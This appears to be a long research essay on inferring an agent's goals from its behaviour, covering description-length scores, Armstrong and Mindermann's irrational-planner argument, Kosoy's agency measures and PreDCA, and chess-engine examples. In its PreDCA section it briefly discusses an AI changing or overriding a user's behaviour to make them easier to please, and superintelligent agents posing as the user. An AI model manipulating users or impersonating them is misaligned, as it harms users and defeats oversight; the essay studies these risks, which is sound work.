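Under the uniform action baseline, the shopper picks each item at random from those left, so there are 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 = 43,680 equally likely sequences. The shopper picks the four red things in 24 of these, or 1 in 1,820, so that goal scores 10.8 bits. Only one sequence has the red things in alphabetical order, and the same one matches the list, so both of those goals score 15.4 bits.

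We chose the description lengths for illustration: 6 bits for "red things", 4 more for "in alphabetical order", and 18 for the list (4 for each item and 2 for "the following"). For the program baseline, we assume that 3 bits are enough to turn a stated goal into a policy, since a program only has to look through the basket for something that fits. A policy for red things takes 9 bits, and one for the alphabetical goal takes 13. The 13-bit program also reproduces the list, so the list can't score more than 13 either.

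| Goal | K(U), stipulated | Score, uniform | Net, uniform | Score, program | Net, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red things | 6 | 10.8 | +4.8 | at most 9 | at most +3 |
| Red things in alphabetical order | 10 | 15.4 | +5.4 | at most 13 | at most +3 |
| The literal list | 18 | 15.4 | −2.6 | at most 13 | at most −5 |

(The last two goals have different description lengths because they would disagree about a different basket.)

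Four items can come in 24 orders, so under uniform actions the order is worth log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. Stating the alphabetical rule takes 4 bits, which leaves that goal about 0.6 bits ahead of the plain one. Each extra bit of net score doubles a goal's odds, so the alphabetical goal is favored by 3 to 2. If stating the rule took 5 bits, the plain goal would be favored by 4 to 3. A different programming language could easily add that one bit and change the conclusion about whether Alice cares about alphabetical order.

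Under the program baseline, the first two goals have the same limit, because the alphabetical clause lengthens the policy as much as it lengthens the goal. The clause can even count against the goal if Alice works down an alphabetical list of the basket's contents. The 9-bit program that takes red things as it comes to them then produces the same sequence, so the alphabetical goal scores at most 9 bits and its net score is at most −1. Under uniform actions its net score is still +5.4, so the alphabetical order counts as part of what Alice wants, even though it comes only from the list.

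Under uniform actions, a second basket of the same kind would help a lot in distinguishing the two goals. If Alice again took the red things alphabetically, the odds for the alphabetical goal would rise to 36 to 1. If she took them in another order, the odds would favor the plain goal by about 2,400 to 1 (counting one point for each basket handled correctly).

The second basket changes the result much less under the program baseline. By this report's estimate, the plain goal would lead by only about 2 to 1 after Alice broke the alphabetical order. The estimate assumes that the programs that pick red things in an arbitrary order are spread evenly over the possible orders, so about one in twelve picks at least one basket in alphabetical order by chance. These programs and the 13-bit one keep the alphabetical goal's score near 12 bits. Unlike a likelihood ratio, the rule doesn't factor in that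 a shopper who cared about the alphabet would probably have picked both baskets in alphabetical order.

A goal can have a high net score under the program baseline only if achieving it takes many more bits than stating it. Suppose Alice wants ripe fruit, and finds all four ripe items in each of twenty baskets of 16. Stating the goal takes 12 bits, but the shortest program that picks as well as she does is 40 bits long and judges ripeness by colour, smell and firmness. (These figures are also stipulated.) The net score could then reach +28 under the program baseline, compared with +205 under uniform actions. Some of the 40 bits encode facts about fruit, though, and Kosoy's 2020 definition would count those bits against the score as beliefs.

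### Wanting red things, or hating them and choosing badly

All of this assumes that Alice is reasonably good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function, which plays the part of the utility function here, paired with a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the whole policy and has to work out the reward function and the planner from it.

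Any reward function fits the person's policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs what the person does. An AI that picks one of the fitting reward functions and maximizes it could score very badly on the person's real one. In the worst case, it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy would.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual remedy of preferring simple explanations fails, because three absurd pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. The first combines a reward of zero with a planner that always outputs the observed policy. The second combines the tailor-made utility function with a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The third combines the negative of that function with a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest.

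The proof uses a program that takes any pair that fits, applies the planner to the reward function to get the policy, and then builds each of the three absurd pairs from the policy with a few more instructions. Each of the three is therefore at most a few bits longer than the simplest pair. Negating both halves of a sensible pair also takes only a few more instructions. If "Alice wants red things in alphabetical order and chooses well" takes 13 bits, "Alice hates them in that order and chooses as badly as possible" might take 15.

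Penalizing running time does not help. The pair with zero reward runs about as fast as the policy itself, and so do the other two pairs if the planner can read the reward function's source code.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

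One critic replied that the reasonable pair could be complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. The critic also argued that the same reasoning would undermine physics, where one could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens. Armstrong answered that physicists only need to predict events, including what would happen under other conditions, whereas dividing a policy into wants and mistakes adds no predictions. The critic's first point weakens the conjecture, which rests on informal arguments. But it doesn't solve the problem of the negated pair, which is about as simple as the reasonable pair, however complex the latter is.

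### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy has argued since 2020, explicitly against Armstrong, that one can infer goals from behaviour alone. The net score separates the pairs that simplicity leaves tied. If Alice's goal were to avoid red things, every possible selection would do at least as well as hers, so she would score 0 bits. Subtracting a stipulated 7 bits for the goal would give a net score of about −7. A utility function that gives every outcome the same value also scores 0. If it takes 2 bits to state, its net score is −2, which is lower than the net score for "red things" under uniform actions. It is also lower under the program baseline if "red things" comes close to its limit of +3.

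This empty goal is useful as a default. No goal had a program net score above −4 for either the always-off machine or the thermostat, so the goal-inference rule would favour the empty goal for both, which seems right. Under uniform actions, another goal would score far higher than the empty goal in both cases.

The score rules out the avoidance goal by counting only the policies that do at least as well as Alice, not by favouring simplicity. This builds in the assumption that people tend to do better than chance at what they want. Without that assumption, her picks would be equally good evidence that she was trying to avoid red things. MEG lacks it, and gives a goal and its opposite the same value. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because observation alone can't establish it, and they hope that a small number of them will be enough. Their position is closer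 to Kosoy's than it first appears, because Kosoy's formula uses only behaviour as data but contains one of the assumptions they say are needed.

This kind of scoring may not be enough for people with systematic biases. Suppose Alice wants healthy food, but bright colours catch her eye, and she picks the four red items out of 16. Eight of the 16 are healthy, including all four red ones. Four items picked at random would all be healthy 1 time in 26, so her picks score 4.7 bits on the healthy goal. If we assume that "healthy things" takes 8 bits to describe and "red things" takes 6, the net scores are −3.3 and 4.8, which favours "red things" by about 280 to 1. Scoring against random programs probably ranks the two goals in the same order. Some supporters of PreDCA expect a preference for simple goals to filter out biases, because they assume biases are more complex than values, but in this example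 the bias is simpler than the value.

Kosoy's answer to this is that people who learn they are behaving irrationally often change what they do, which suggests that the irrationality is not part of their preferences. A policy covers every history, including one in which somebody tells Alice she has been choosing by colour. If she then starts reading the labels, "red things" fits her whole policy much less well. This is a strong point in theory, but an observer who has only seen her empty one basket doesn't know how she would react.

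A poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows how much can depend on such unobserved cases. Alice has a strong hand against Bob and calls instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confident play, that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, yet both explain the call. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would usually show which one she has, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who interpret such evidence already rely on normative assumptions.

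### A uniqueness conjecture that failed

If behaviour determines goals, two very different utility functions shouldn't explain the same highly intelligent policy. Kosoy doesn't expect behaviour to determine goals in simple systems, since there is no natural way to assign a utility function to a rock. It should do so when the policy is very intelligent, and in 2023 Kosoy proposed a precise version of this claim for the extreme case.

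The extreme case uses AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which starts from the Solomonoff prior and always maximizes expected utility. Kosoy conjectured that if two computable utility functions have the same AIXI policy, the functions are locally equivalent: around any course of events, one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Such rescaling never changes a choice between gambles, so if the conjecture is true, the policy determines everything important about the utility function.

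The conjecture is false as stated. A reader asked about changes to the utility function far from anything the policy does, and Kosoy agreed that these give counterexamples. One can take an action that the policy never chooses and set the utility of everything that follows it to zero. For example, if Alice never starts with a lemon, a utility function that gives zero to every selection starting with a lemon has the same optimal picks as the original. Subtracting K(U) gives the original a higher score, but only by the few bits it takes to state the exception.

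Kosoy suggested several repairs, including utility functions that depend only on observations. Another reader then gave a counterexample to that repair, in which a light is on or off at each step. Let k be the number of steps before it first goes off. The two utility functions are

U₁ = 1 − 2^(−k) and U₂ = 1 − 3^(−k)

Under plausible assumptions about the Solomonoff prior, the best policy for both is to repeat a single action forever. But near the outcome where the light stays on forever, neither is a rescaled version of the other, because the ratio between their distances from 1 is (3/2)^k, which grows with k.

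The difference would matter to an AI that acts on the inferred goal. Suppose it can keep the light on for exactly two steps, or take a gamble with a 60 per cent chance that the light stays on forever and a 40 per cent chance that it lasts one step. By this report's calculation, the gamble scores higher under U₁ (0.80 against 0.75), while the two certain steps score higher under U₂ (0.89 against 0.87). The original policy never faced this choice, so it provides no evidence about which is right.

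This counterexample doesn't settle the case Kosoy cares about most, which is highly intelligent policies. Its policy repeats one action, which takes a very short program, so it isn't highly intelligent by Kosoy's measure. The reader who found the counterexample suspects that the problem persists for policies that no program can match, but constructing an example is hard. One of Kosoy's other repairs requires the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take, but it is unclear how to extend this to agents of limited intelligence, such as people.

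### Finding the user

PreDCA uses the score for more than ranking goals. According to the essay *PreDCA*, the AI first looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing. Infinitely many programs would produce any precursor's observed behaviour, and the AI chooses the one with the highest net score. It then discards candidates that are not closely connected to it or whose score g is outside the range expected for humans. The limits on g should help exclude superintelligent agents elsewhere that try to pose as the user.

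Scores measured against uniformly random actions have no stable human range, because they grow with every hour of observation. The perfect thermostat, taking one reading a minute, needs 30 days to match the 43,200 bits that a person could score in four hours. If the thermostat could have let the computer overheat, it is also a precursor, and its net score would be high enough to make it look like an agent. The AI would have to exclude it another way, such as with a rough model of what a human is.

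The program baseline excludes the thermostat, whose score never rises above about 7 bits. A person's score would also stop growing, at the description length of the person's policy, so a fixed human range would make sense, but nobody knows or can compute where it lies. The filter also depends on a superintelligence scoring higher than a person, which is doubtful when the baseline ignores computing time.

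Under either baseline, choosing the program with the highest net score can also select the wrong one. A program that matches everything Alice has done so far, but would act more skilfully than her in new situations, can have a higher net score than an accurate model of her. The limit on g would exclude only extreme cases, so the AI would have to rule out most of these programs using its other evidence about which programs are running in the world. Kosoy has suggested using description length to choose among the programs that remain.

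The baseline also affects what the AI would do for the user it finds. If the baseline is uniformly random actions, a habit that Alice repeats often enough becomes part of the inferred goal. The AI might then insist on alphabetical order even when she would rather have her groceries sooner. If the baseline is random programs, the AI may be unable to tell whether she cares about the habit. Kosoy thinks such ambiguities can probably be resolved arbitrarily or by choosing cautiously between the candidate goals. That seems fine for the order of the groceries, but less so for a habit that Alice is trying to break.

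PreDCA infers the goal only from the user as they were before the AI existed, so that the AI gains nothing by changing Alice into someone easier to please. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same danger. They show that an AI can expect to gain by overriding a person's behaviour if it assigns even a small probability to the possibility that the new behaviour reflects what the person really wants.

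Even a repaired uniqueness theorem would cover only agents in the limit of unbounded intelligence, who already achieve their goals as well as possible and have little use for an assistant. People, who do need help, have finite scores, and Kosoy notes that errors in the inferred goal could then cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. Kosoy proposes giving the AI a definite advantage over the user, such as more observations or a faster computer, and proving that the user ends up better off than they would have been alone.

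## A chess player

Nobody knows where a person's score would stop growing under the program baseline, but for a single goal, such as winning at chess, the size of a program that does as well as the person gives an upper limit. The score counts every policy that does at least as well as the observed one, so if a short program plays as well as a grandmaster, the score for the grandmaster's chess can't be more bits than the program contains, however long a full description of the grandmaster would be.

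### Chess in 4,096 bytes

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a tournament for chess programs, has a side event for very small ones. Chessdom's *Tiniest of engines produce a 3000 ELO+ show at TCEC 4k* gives the size limit as 4,096 bytes (32,768 bits), about the length of 700 words of English, and rates the play as above grandmaster level.

Two of the strongest entrants are 4ku and ice4. *4ku* (kz04px), the engine's public code repository, lists the compressed version at 3,937 bytes. *CEGT* (Schüle, 2024), a rating list for chess engines, gives 4ku 5.1 an Elo rating of 2910 and ice4 5.0 a rating of 2913 on a single processor, give or take 17 points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% against them. Schüle tested the ordinary build of 4ku, which is too big for the tournament, but kz04px expects the compressed build to play the same.

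Ratings from different lists are hard to compare. After ice4 finished the main stage of a 4k event unbeaten, Chessdom's *Ice4 is the strongest 4k chess engine* reported a TCEC rating of 3041, well above Schüle's figure. Hardware may explain part of the gap. According to *Ice4* (2023), a blog entry about an earlier version, the TCEC build used 101 threads and 96 gibibytes of memory for its table of stored positions. On Schüle's list, both small engines are about 700 points behind Stockfish 17, the leading full-size engine, so each would score only one or two points against it in 100 games.

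The 32,768 bits don't include the C++ compiler and decompression program that the compressed version of 4ku needs, so the figure is an upper limit only in a programming language that has both built in. Also, an engine that searches until its time runs out can play different moves on a faster computer. Having it examine a set number of positions per move makes it a fixed policy.

Weaker players have lower limits. H. G. Muller's MicroMax is 1,433 characters long and, according to ChessBase's *The world's smallest chess engines*, gives a decent game. Anyone who plays no better than MicroMax can score at most 11,464 bits for winning at chess.

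These are only upper limits, since shorter programs may play just as well. In *4ku 3.0*, Masaitis estimated that version 3.0 of 4ku was more than 300 points stronger than version 1.0, although both had to fit into 4,096 bytes. A player as strong as version 1.0 probably needs much less space.

### Networks that play without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network with 270 million parameters to play chess without looking ahead. They took positions from 10 million human games and used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced about 15 billion training examples. The network estimates the value of every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. Its blitz rating on Lichess was 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against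 other programs.

Assuming 16 bits per parameter, listing the network takes 4.3 billion bits, about 130,000 times as many as a 4,096-byte engine. Orseau and colleagues describe a similar contrast in AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without search. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the goal of winning at Go can be stated very briefly. They use it as an example of a system that only reacts to its inputs but still strongly invites an explanation in terms of goals.

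The length of the weights doesn't enter the score directly. If a small engine wins at least as often as the network against the same opponents, then

score of the network for winning ≤ length of the small engine ≤ 32,768 bits

up to the usual constant. The network's other 4.3 billion bits earn nothing for this goal, because a player doesn't need them to do this well.

The small engines may be as strong as this network, but that is less certain. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament between engines, the network finished 636 points behind Stockfish 16 with 1.5 seconds per position. On Schüle's list, 4ku is 712 points behind Stockfish 17. The two gaps are similar, but the versions, thinking times and opponents all differ, so only a match would settle it.

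A slower version of the small engine would probably be enough. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic researcher tunes chess software to turn a 200 MHz Pentium Pro* reports that Nicholas Carlini adapted Stockfish to a computer from 1995, where it reached a rating of 2850 with one second per move, 3100 with ten seconds and almost 3200 with thirty. The program baseline doesn't count running time, so it includes versions of 4ku that search for a thousand times as long, and their code is only a few bits longer than the original's.

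Some networks may also have short descriptions of their own. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a network from the Leela Chess Zero project that plays at grandmaster level without search and won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. Leela's networks learned from games against themselves, so in principle one could recreate the weights from the rules of chess, the training code and a starting value for the random-number generator by running the whole training process again. Recreating the network of Ruoss and colleagues would also require the human games it learned from.

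The cap applies to one goal at a time. Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a large language model, which had a rating of 1755 against other programs on Lichess. A 4,096-byte engine limits this model's score for winning at chess, but not for answering questions about history. Likewise, it limits a grandmaster's score for winning at chess, but not for raising children or running a business.

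### One game or 160

For the uniform action baseline, suppose that a player has 35 legal moves at each of 40 turns, and that only one of them is good enough to keep the win in hand. Suppose too that the opponent's replies are fixed in advance. (All of this is stipulated for illustration. Ruoss and colleagues give an average of roughly 30 legal moves.) A random table wins the game with probability 35^(−40), so a win is worth

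40 · log₂35 ≈ 205 bits

Over a single game, the program baseline gives at most about the same score as the uniform baseline, because a random program can win by listing the right 40 moves, which takes about 205 bits. A list for two games takes 410 bits. After about 160 games, the list is longer than the 32,768-bit engine, so the engine is a shorter way to win them all. The program score can't rise further after that, while the uniform score keeps growing by 205 bits per game. The break-even length is about 6,400 moves, compared with 7 for the thermostat.

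A position often has several adequate moves. If the number of adequate moves at each turn is *a*, a game is worth 40·log₂(35/*a*) bits, so each doubling of *a* lowers the value by 40 bits.

| Adequate moves per turn | Bits per game, uniform | Games until the cap binds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 | 160 |
| 2 | 165 | 198 |
| 3 | 142 | 231 |
| 5 | 112 | 292 |
| 10 | 72 | 453 |

Real games contain both kinds of position. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows one in which only a single king move saves the draw, and the searchless network CF-240M finds it. Ruoss and colleagues show one of the other kind, in which one move forces checkmate in three, another forces it in five, and there are other ways to win.

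The table also assumes that the player wins every game. If the player instead wins only half, with one adequate move per turn and no draws, a random policy can match that result by winning any half of the games. The score then falls to about 102 bits per game by this report's calculation, and it reaches the cap after about 320 games.

Restricting policies to depend only on the current position would matter much less here than it did for the thermostat. Ruoss and colleagues found that almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in their network's training data. A table with one row per position would therefore need new rows in nearly every game, and the uniform score would grow almost as fast as before.

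### "Win" or "play exactly these moves"

Suppose a 4,096-byte chess engine always plays the same move in the same situation. One candidate goal for it is to win, and another is the tailor-made goal of playing exactly the moves it plays.

We assume that "win" takes 20 bits to specify, which is realistic only if something outside the player reports the result of each game. Otherwise the goal has to include the rules, which are not very long either. Pazzarelli's *Are tiny chess programs still a thing?* describes a JavaScript program of less than a kilobyte that plays chess and handles castling, en passant, promotion and checkmate.

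We also assume that the engine wins every game, that there are two adequate moves at each turn, and that the tailor-made goal takes 4 bits more than the shortest description of the moves. The shortest description is a list of the moves for about the first 160 games, and the engine itself after that.

| Games | Goal | Net, uniform | Net, program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Win | +16,497 | at most about +16,500 |
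| 100 | Exactly these moves | −4 | −4 |
| 1,000 | Win | +165,151 | at most +32,748 |
| 1,000 | Exactly these moves | +172,399 | −4 |

Under uniform actions, the tailor-made goal overtakes "win" after about 820 games. To match the engine exactly, a random policy has to choose the engine's move from the two adequate ones each turn, but it can win with either. The tailor-made goal therefore gains 40 bits on "win" in every game, while the penalty for its longer description, about 32,750 bits, applies only once. With three adequate moves per turn, it overtakes "win" after about 520 games.

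Under the program baseline, the tailor-made goal stays at −4, as it did for the always-off machine. "Win" stays ahead as long as it scores more than 16 bits.

The uniform result depends on the engine being predictable. If the engine chose between the two adequate moves by flipping a coin, the description of the tailor-made goal would have to include each flip. It would grow by 40 bits per game, exactly as much as the goal's score grows relative to "win", so the goal would never catch up. It would also never catch up if every position had only one adequate move and the engine always played it.

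A heavier penalty on complex goals only delays the problem. Orseau and colleagues suggest a penalty of twice the goal's length in one version of their method, to offset a penalty on slow devices that would otherwise make everything look like an agent. In the chess example, the tailor-made goal would then need about 1,640 games to overtake "win".

The network of Ruoss and colleagues sometimes dithers in winning positions, because several moves look equally good to it and it does not remember which plan it was following. It can draw or even lose such games. Like Alice's alphabetical order, the dithering would eventually count as something the network wants under the uniform baseline, and a helpful AI would dither on its behalf. (For a player that takes 4.3 billion bits to describe, this would happen only after about 108 million games.)

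### Credit for skill that fits in a small file

A cap of 32,768 bits may seem too low for a grandmaster, who needed years of practice, or for a network trained on 15 billion examples. It may also seem wrong that a player who wins 10,000 games can score no higher than one who wins 200.

However, even with the cap, a stronger chess player never scores lower than a weaker one for the same goal, under either baseline. If ice4 beats a grandmaster more often than not, it should score at least as high as the grandmaster for the goal of winning. The choice of baseline matters when we compare one goal with another, or ask whether a system has a goal at all.

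For those purposes, the cap is mostly right. After someone has seen 200 games, another win by the same engine gives them no new reason to prefer "it wants to win" over "it runs this program". For the same reason, the always-off machine did not look more purposeful with every step. Anyone who wants a chess engine's score to grow without limit has to explain why the always-off machine's score should not do the same.

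A score of 32,768 bits is high. The thermostat could reach only about 7 bits, less than the length of its own goal. If no program much shorter than 32,768 bits plays as well as ice4, its program net score is above 30,000 bits, and there is overwhelming reason to treat it as something that tries to win. This would support Orseau and colleagues' judgement about the Go network, but for a different reason. The evidence for a goal would be that every program that wins as often is much longer than the words "win the game". The length of the network's list of weights is not evidence, because a network with random weights is just as long.

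A chess engine may score lower if running time is ignored, because much of its code is there to save time. Ice4's table of stored positions, for example, lets it avoid analysing the same position twice. A program without such code could play the same moves by searching longer, and one that searched every line to the end would play perfectly with little more than the rules of chess. Compared with that program, the engine's score would shrink towards the length of the rules, and most of what the programmers achieved in the 4,096 bytes of 4ku and ice4 would add nothing to it.

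Here the low credit does look like an error. Choosing a good move within a few seconds is a large part of being good at chess, for people as well as for programs. The usual penalty for the logarithm of running time would not correct this by itself. Thinking ten times as long would add only 3.3 bits to the penalty, but on Carlini's old computer it added 250 rating points, nearly as much as Masaitis estimated 4ku had gained over two major versions.

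## A short program that plans by brute force

A program that plays perfect chess needs to contain little more than the rules of the game if its running time doesn't count. The same is true for every problem that a program can solve by trying every possibility. The main objection to the program baseline is therefore that it may give almost no credit for planning, however hard the problem is.

### The cap for planners

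Let U be a goal and M a model of the world, meaning a program that calculates how likely each observation is after any history. For a task with a fixed number of steps, a general planner can list every possible policy, use M to calculate the expected utility of each, and follow the first one with the highest expected utility. In the ten-day umbrella example, it would compare 2^2,046 policies. The planner needs only a few lines of code, which stay the same for every U and M.

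If the code takes c bits, the planner for U and M is a program of at most K(U,M) + c bits, where K(U,M) is the length of the shortest program that produces both. No policy does better on U than the planner, so the planner always counts towards the probability that defines the score. Hence, for every policy π,

g(π|U) ≤ K(U,M) + c

*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) makes the same point about chess, go and backgammon.

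Subtracting K(U,M) from the score leaves at most c bits, whatever the system does. The net scores in earlier sections subtract only K(U), so they can be higher by at most about K(M), the description length of the world model. Dennett's improved thermostat had a net score of about 190 bits under the stipulated figures. Apart from c bits for the planner, those bits would all have to describe facts about the world, such as what shivering looks like and which fuel dealers are reliable. The c bits mean little, because changing the programming language can easily alter a net score by as much.

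Kosoy raised this objection in the comment of May 2020, noting that "the best policy for U, given beliefs ζ" describes a policy in K(U) + K(ζ) bits plus a constant. Kosoy first concluded that description length alone could not define goal-directedness, and so included computing time in the definition. Kosoy then added the simpler version without computing time, after noticing that the objection can be avoided if the beliefs are the Solomonoff prior. The planner has to calculate expected utilities exactly, and no program can do that with this prior because it is uncomputable.

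### Kosoy's 2023 measure

In 2023 Kosoy used the same way out in a new agency measure, which evaluates a policy on whichever goal and beliefs fit it best:

g(π) = max over U and M of [K(π′) − K(U,M)]

Here π′ is the shortest policy that does at least as well as π on U. M is now a universal programming language, and the agent's beliefs are the Solomonoff prior for that language. Unlike g(π|U), g(π) is already a net score.

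The measure has four known properties:

- AIXI, the ideal agent that plans with the Solomonoff prior, has infinite g, because no program does as well.
- A computable policy has a g of at most about K(π). Kosoy reads g as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.
- For every n, some computable policy has a g of at least n, and nearly all the bits of its description count.
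- Changing the language in which we measure K changes g by at most a constant.

The proof of the third property, reconstructed here, starts with a goal for which no program matches AIXI. There are finitely many programs shorter than n bits, so even the best of them falls short of AIXI by some gap. A long enough table of AIXI's first actions comes closer to AIXI than that, so some computable policies beat all the short programs. Any policy that does at least as well as the shortest of these policies also beats the short programs, so it can't be shorter. The g of that shortest policy is therefore at least its own length, minus a constant for the goal and beliefs.

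Kosoy also defines two variants that use probabilities:

g′(π) = max over U and M of [−log₂ Pr(U,M) − K(U,M)]

g″(π) = log₂ of the average of 1 / Pr(U,M)

Pr(U,M) is the probability that a random program's policy does at least as well as π. The variant g′ is the net score under the program baseline, for the best-fitting goal and beliefs. The average in g″ is over randomly drawn goals and beliefs, and it equals the total of the weights that the goal-inference rule assigns to all candidates before we scale them to add up to 1.

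Up to a constant, g′ is the smallest of the three. It can't exceed g, as shown earlier, or g″, because the average includes the best-fitting goal. Nobody knows whether all three agree up to a constant. Kosoy slightly prefers g, because the third property may not fully hold for the variants. For g′, Kosoy knows only that computable policies can reach any value, not that nearly all of their bits count.

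A policy that runs on a machine with n internal states takes up to about n log n bits to write out, and Kosoy had asked whether g can be nearly that large. A reader tried to bring back the short planner by proposing a program that tries all machines up to a given size and imitates the best one, which would make g far smaller. Kosoy replied that no program can determine which machine does best, because that again involves the Solomonoff prior. A program could approximate the prior if it contained some digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, but those digits would make it longer.

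The reader also suggested requiring utilities that a program can compare exactly. According to Kosoy, such a utility function can depend only on a finite number of steps. Its best policy then has a finite description, which puts an upper limit on g.

### A planner with an enormous budget

Another reader argued that strong planners would have a low g anyway. AIXI-tl is a computable relative of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. If a single number n sets both limits, the planner for a goal U takes C + K(U) + K(n) bits, where C is the length of the general algorithm.

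A huge n can have a very short description. The Ackermann function A(k,k) is 7 for k = 2 and 61 for k = 3, but for k = 4 it is already 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3. Specifying k takes only about log₂k bits, so the planner with n = A(k,k) has a length of at most

C + K(U) + log₂k

The planner's net score on its own goal U is therefore at most C + log₂k. A different goal V might fit the planner better, so the reader considered two cases. If V is at most C bits simpler than U, then g is at most 2C + log₂k. If V is more than C bits simpler, the reader assumed that a planner with the same budget but aimed at V would do at least as well on V. That planner takes C + K(V) + log₂k bits, so g is at most C + log₂k. If C is 500 bits, a figure chosen for illustration, a planner with k = 4 has a g of at most 1,002 bits.

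This report extends the argument to weaker agents. Suppose that, for every goal and set of beliefs, the planner given them does at least as well as an agent π. Then g(π) is also at most C + log₂k. This presumably covers people and every computer anyone will build, so they would all score within roughly the lowest C bits of the measure's scale.

The argument has two gaps. The first is that the assumption about V may not hold for every goal, which the reader conceded, though they thought exceptions would be strange. The second is that even an enormous budget may not bring the planner close to ideal. *On the Computability of AIXI* proves that a program can find the choices of an agent within any fixed margin of the best, but only in the limit. Such a program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on a good one, but it can never determine that it has settled. Some short programs run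 for longer than A(k,k) steps and then halt, and a policy that contained information about them could outperform the planner. The policies with high g in the third property must contain this kind of information. As the reader said, it would be odd for a measure of agency to depend on such information, since ordinary agents have no obvious way to get it.

Kosoy agreed the point was important and called the measure that ignores computing time a toy model. A more realistic measure would replace K with a complexity measure that accounts for the computation required, such as the one from 2020.

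### Charging for computation

Kosoy's 2020 measure of complexity, C(π), treats a policy as a machine with a finite set of internal states. At each step, a circuit takes the current state and the latest observation and produces an action and a new state. A program writes out the circuit beforehand. This gives five costs:

| Cost | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Description | length of the program that writes the circuit |
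| Computing time | size of the circuit |
| Computing space | depth of the circuit or bits of memory, whichever is larger |
| Preparation time | running time of the program that writes the circuit |
| Preparation space | memory which that program needs |

Kosoy takes the logarithm of each of the two times, then adds up the five quantities, each multiplied by a weight. The weight on description is 1, and the other weights are adjustable. For a neural network, preparation corresponds to training, and computing corresponds to using the trained network.

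With this measure, a policy has a goal-directed intelligence of at least g if some goal U and beliefs ζ satisfy

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

for every policy π′ that does at least as well as π. The formula has the same form as Kosoy's simpler definition, but the reference prior ζ₀ now also favours environments that are cheap to compute. A short planner no longer makes g small automatically, because finding the best policy can take far more computation than evaluating the goal. Kosoy expects that raising the prices lowers g by at most a constant, so an agent that looks very intelligent when computation is cheap should also do so when it is expensive.

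Kosoy uses logarithms so that searching through n bits costs about as much as writing n bits into the program. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, explains this choice with a search method devised by Leonid Levin. To find an unknown program of L bits that runs for S steps, one has to go through about 2^L programs and run each for about S steps. The logarithm of the total effort is

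L + log₂S

This is the usual form of time-penalized description length. We can also turn it into a baseline by drawing a random program and keeping it with probability 1/S, where S is the number of steps it runs. A program of L bits then has weight 2^(−L)/S, which equals 2 to the power of minus its time-penalized length.

In one of Hernández-Orallo's examples, experimenters show an animal two panels with up to 16 dots each, and it has to choose the panel with fewer dots. A program can do this without counting, by sampling random points on each panel and choosing the panel whose sample is lighter. It is right 74.6 per cent of the time with 10 points per panel and 86.75 per cent with 100. Using ten times as many points hardly lengthens the program and adds only 3.3 bits for time. If time were not counted, the best short policy would sample an enormous number of points.

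### A lock with 20 switches

Suppose a lock has 20 switches and only one setting opens it. The lock displays a scrambled version of this setting. Anyone can test a setting by scrambling it and comparing the result with the display, but there is no quick way to unscramble the display.

For illustration, we assume 10 bits for the goal of opening the lock together with the scrambling rule, 5 for the planner, 2 for "use the following setting" and 3 for "repeat it every time". Testing a setting takes one unit of time. Anything quicker also counts as one unit, which adds no bits because its logarithm is zero. We count only the time taken by the slowest single decision, so running a policy for longer doesn't add bits.

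A random setting opens the lock with a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, so the uniform score is 20 bits. An exhaustive search tests up to 1,048,576 settings, so its time also counts as 20 bits. The two numbers agree because an exhaustive search needs about as many attempts as random guessing.

The planner opens the lock with a 15-bit program if we ignore running time. Counting running time raises its total to 35 bits, which is more than the 22 bits needed for a program with the right setting written into it.

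| Task | Score, uniform | Score, program, time free | Score, program, time priced | Net, program, time priced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open one lock | 20 | at most 15 | at most 22 | at most +12 |
| Open the same lock 100 times | 2,000 | at most 15 | at most 25 | at most +15 |
| Open 100 different locks | 2,000 | at most 15 | at most 35 | at most +25 |
| Thermostat, 100 readings | 100 | at most 7 | at most 7 | at most −13 |

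Without a penalty for time, none of the lock tasks can have a net score above 5 bits, the length of the planner. The penalty counts the search toward the score but leaves the thermostat's score unchanged, because its rule takes only one quick step. It also distinguishes the two series of 100 locks, which get the same score under uniform actions. Writing out 100 different settings would take about 2,000 bits, and searching takes far fewer, but for a single lock it is better to include the setting in the program.

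A program can also combine the two methods. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, works through a search for a single target of n bits, in which the searcher receives the first few bits as a hint. Each bit of the hint halves the search, so with a budget of w tests the searcher needs

n − log₂w bits (with the logarithm rounded down)

For the lock, a program that contains ten of the switch positions still has to test up to 1,024 settings. Each bit written into the program reduces the time penalty by one bit.

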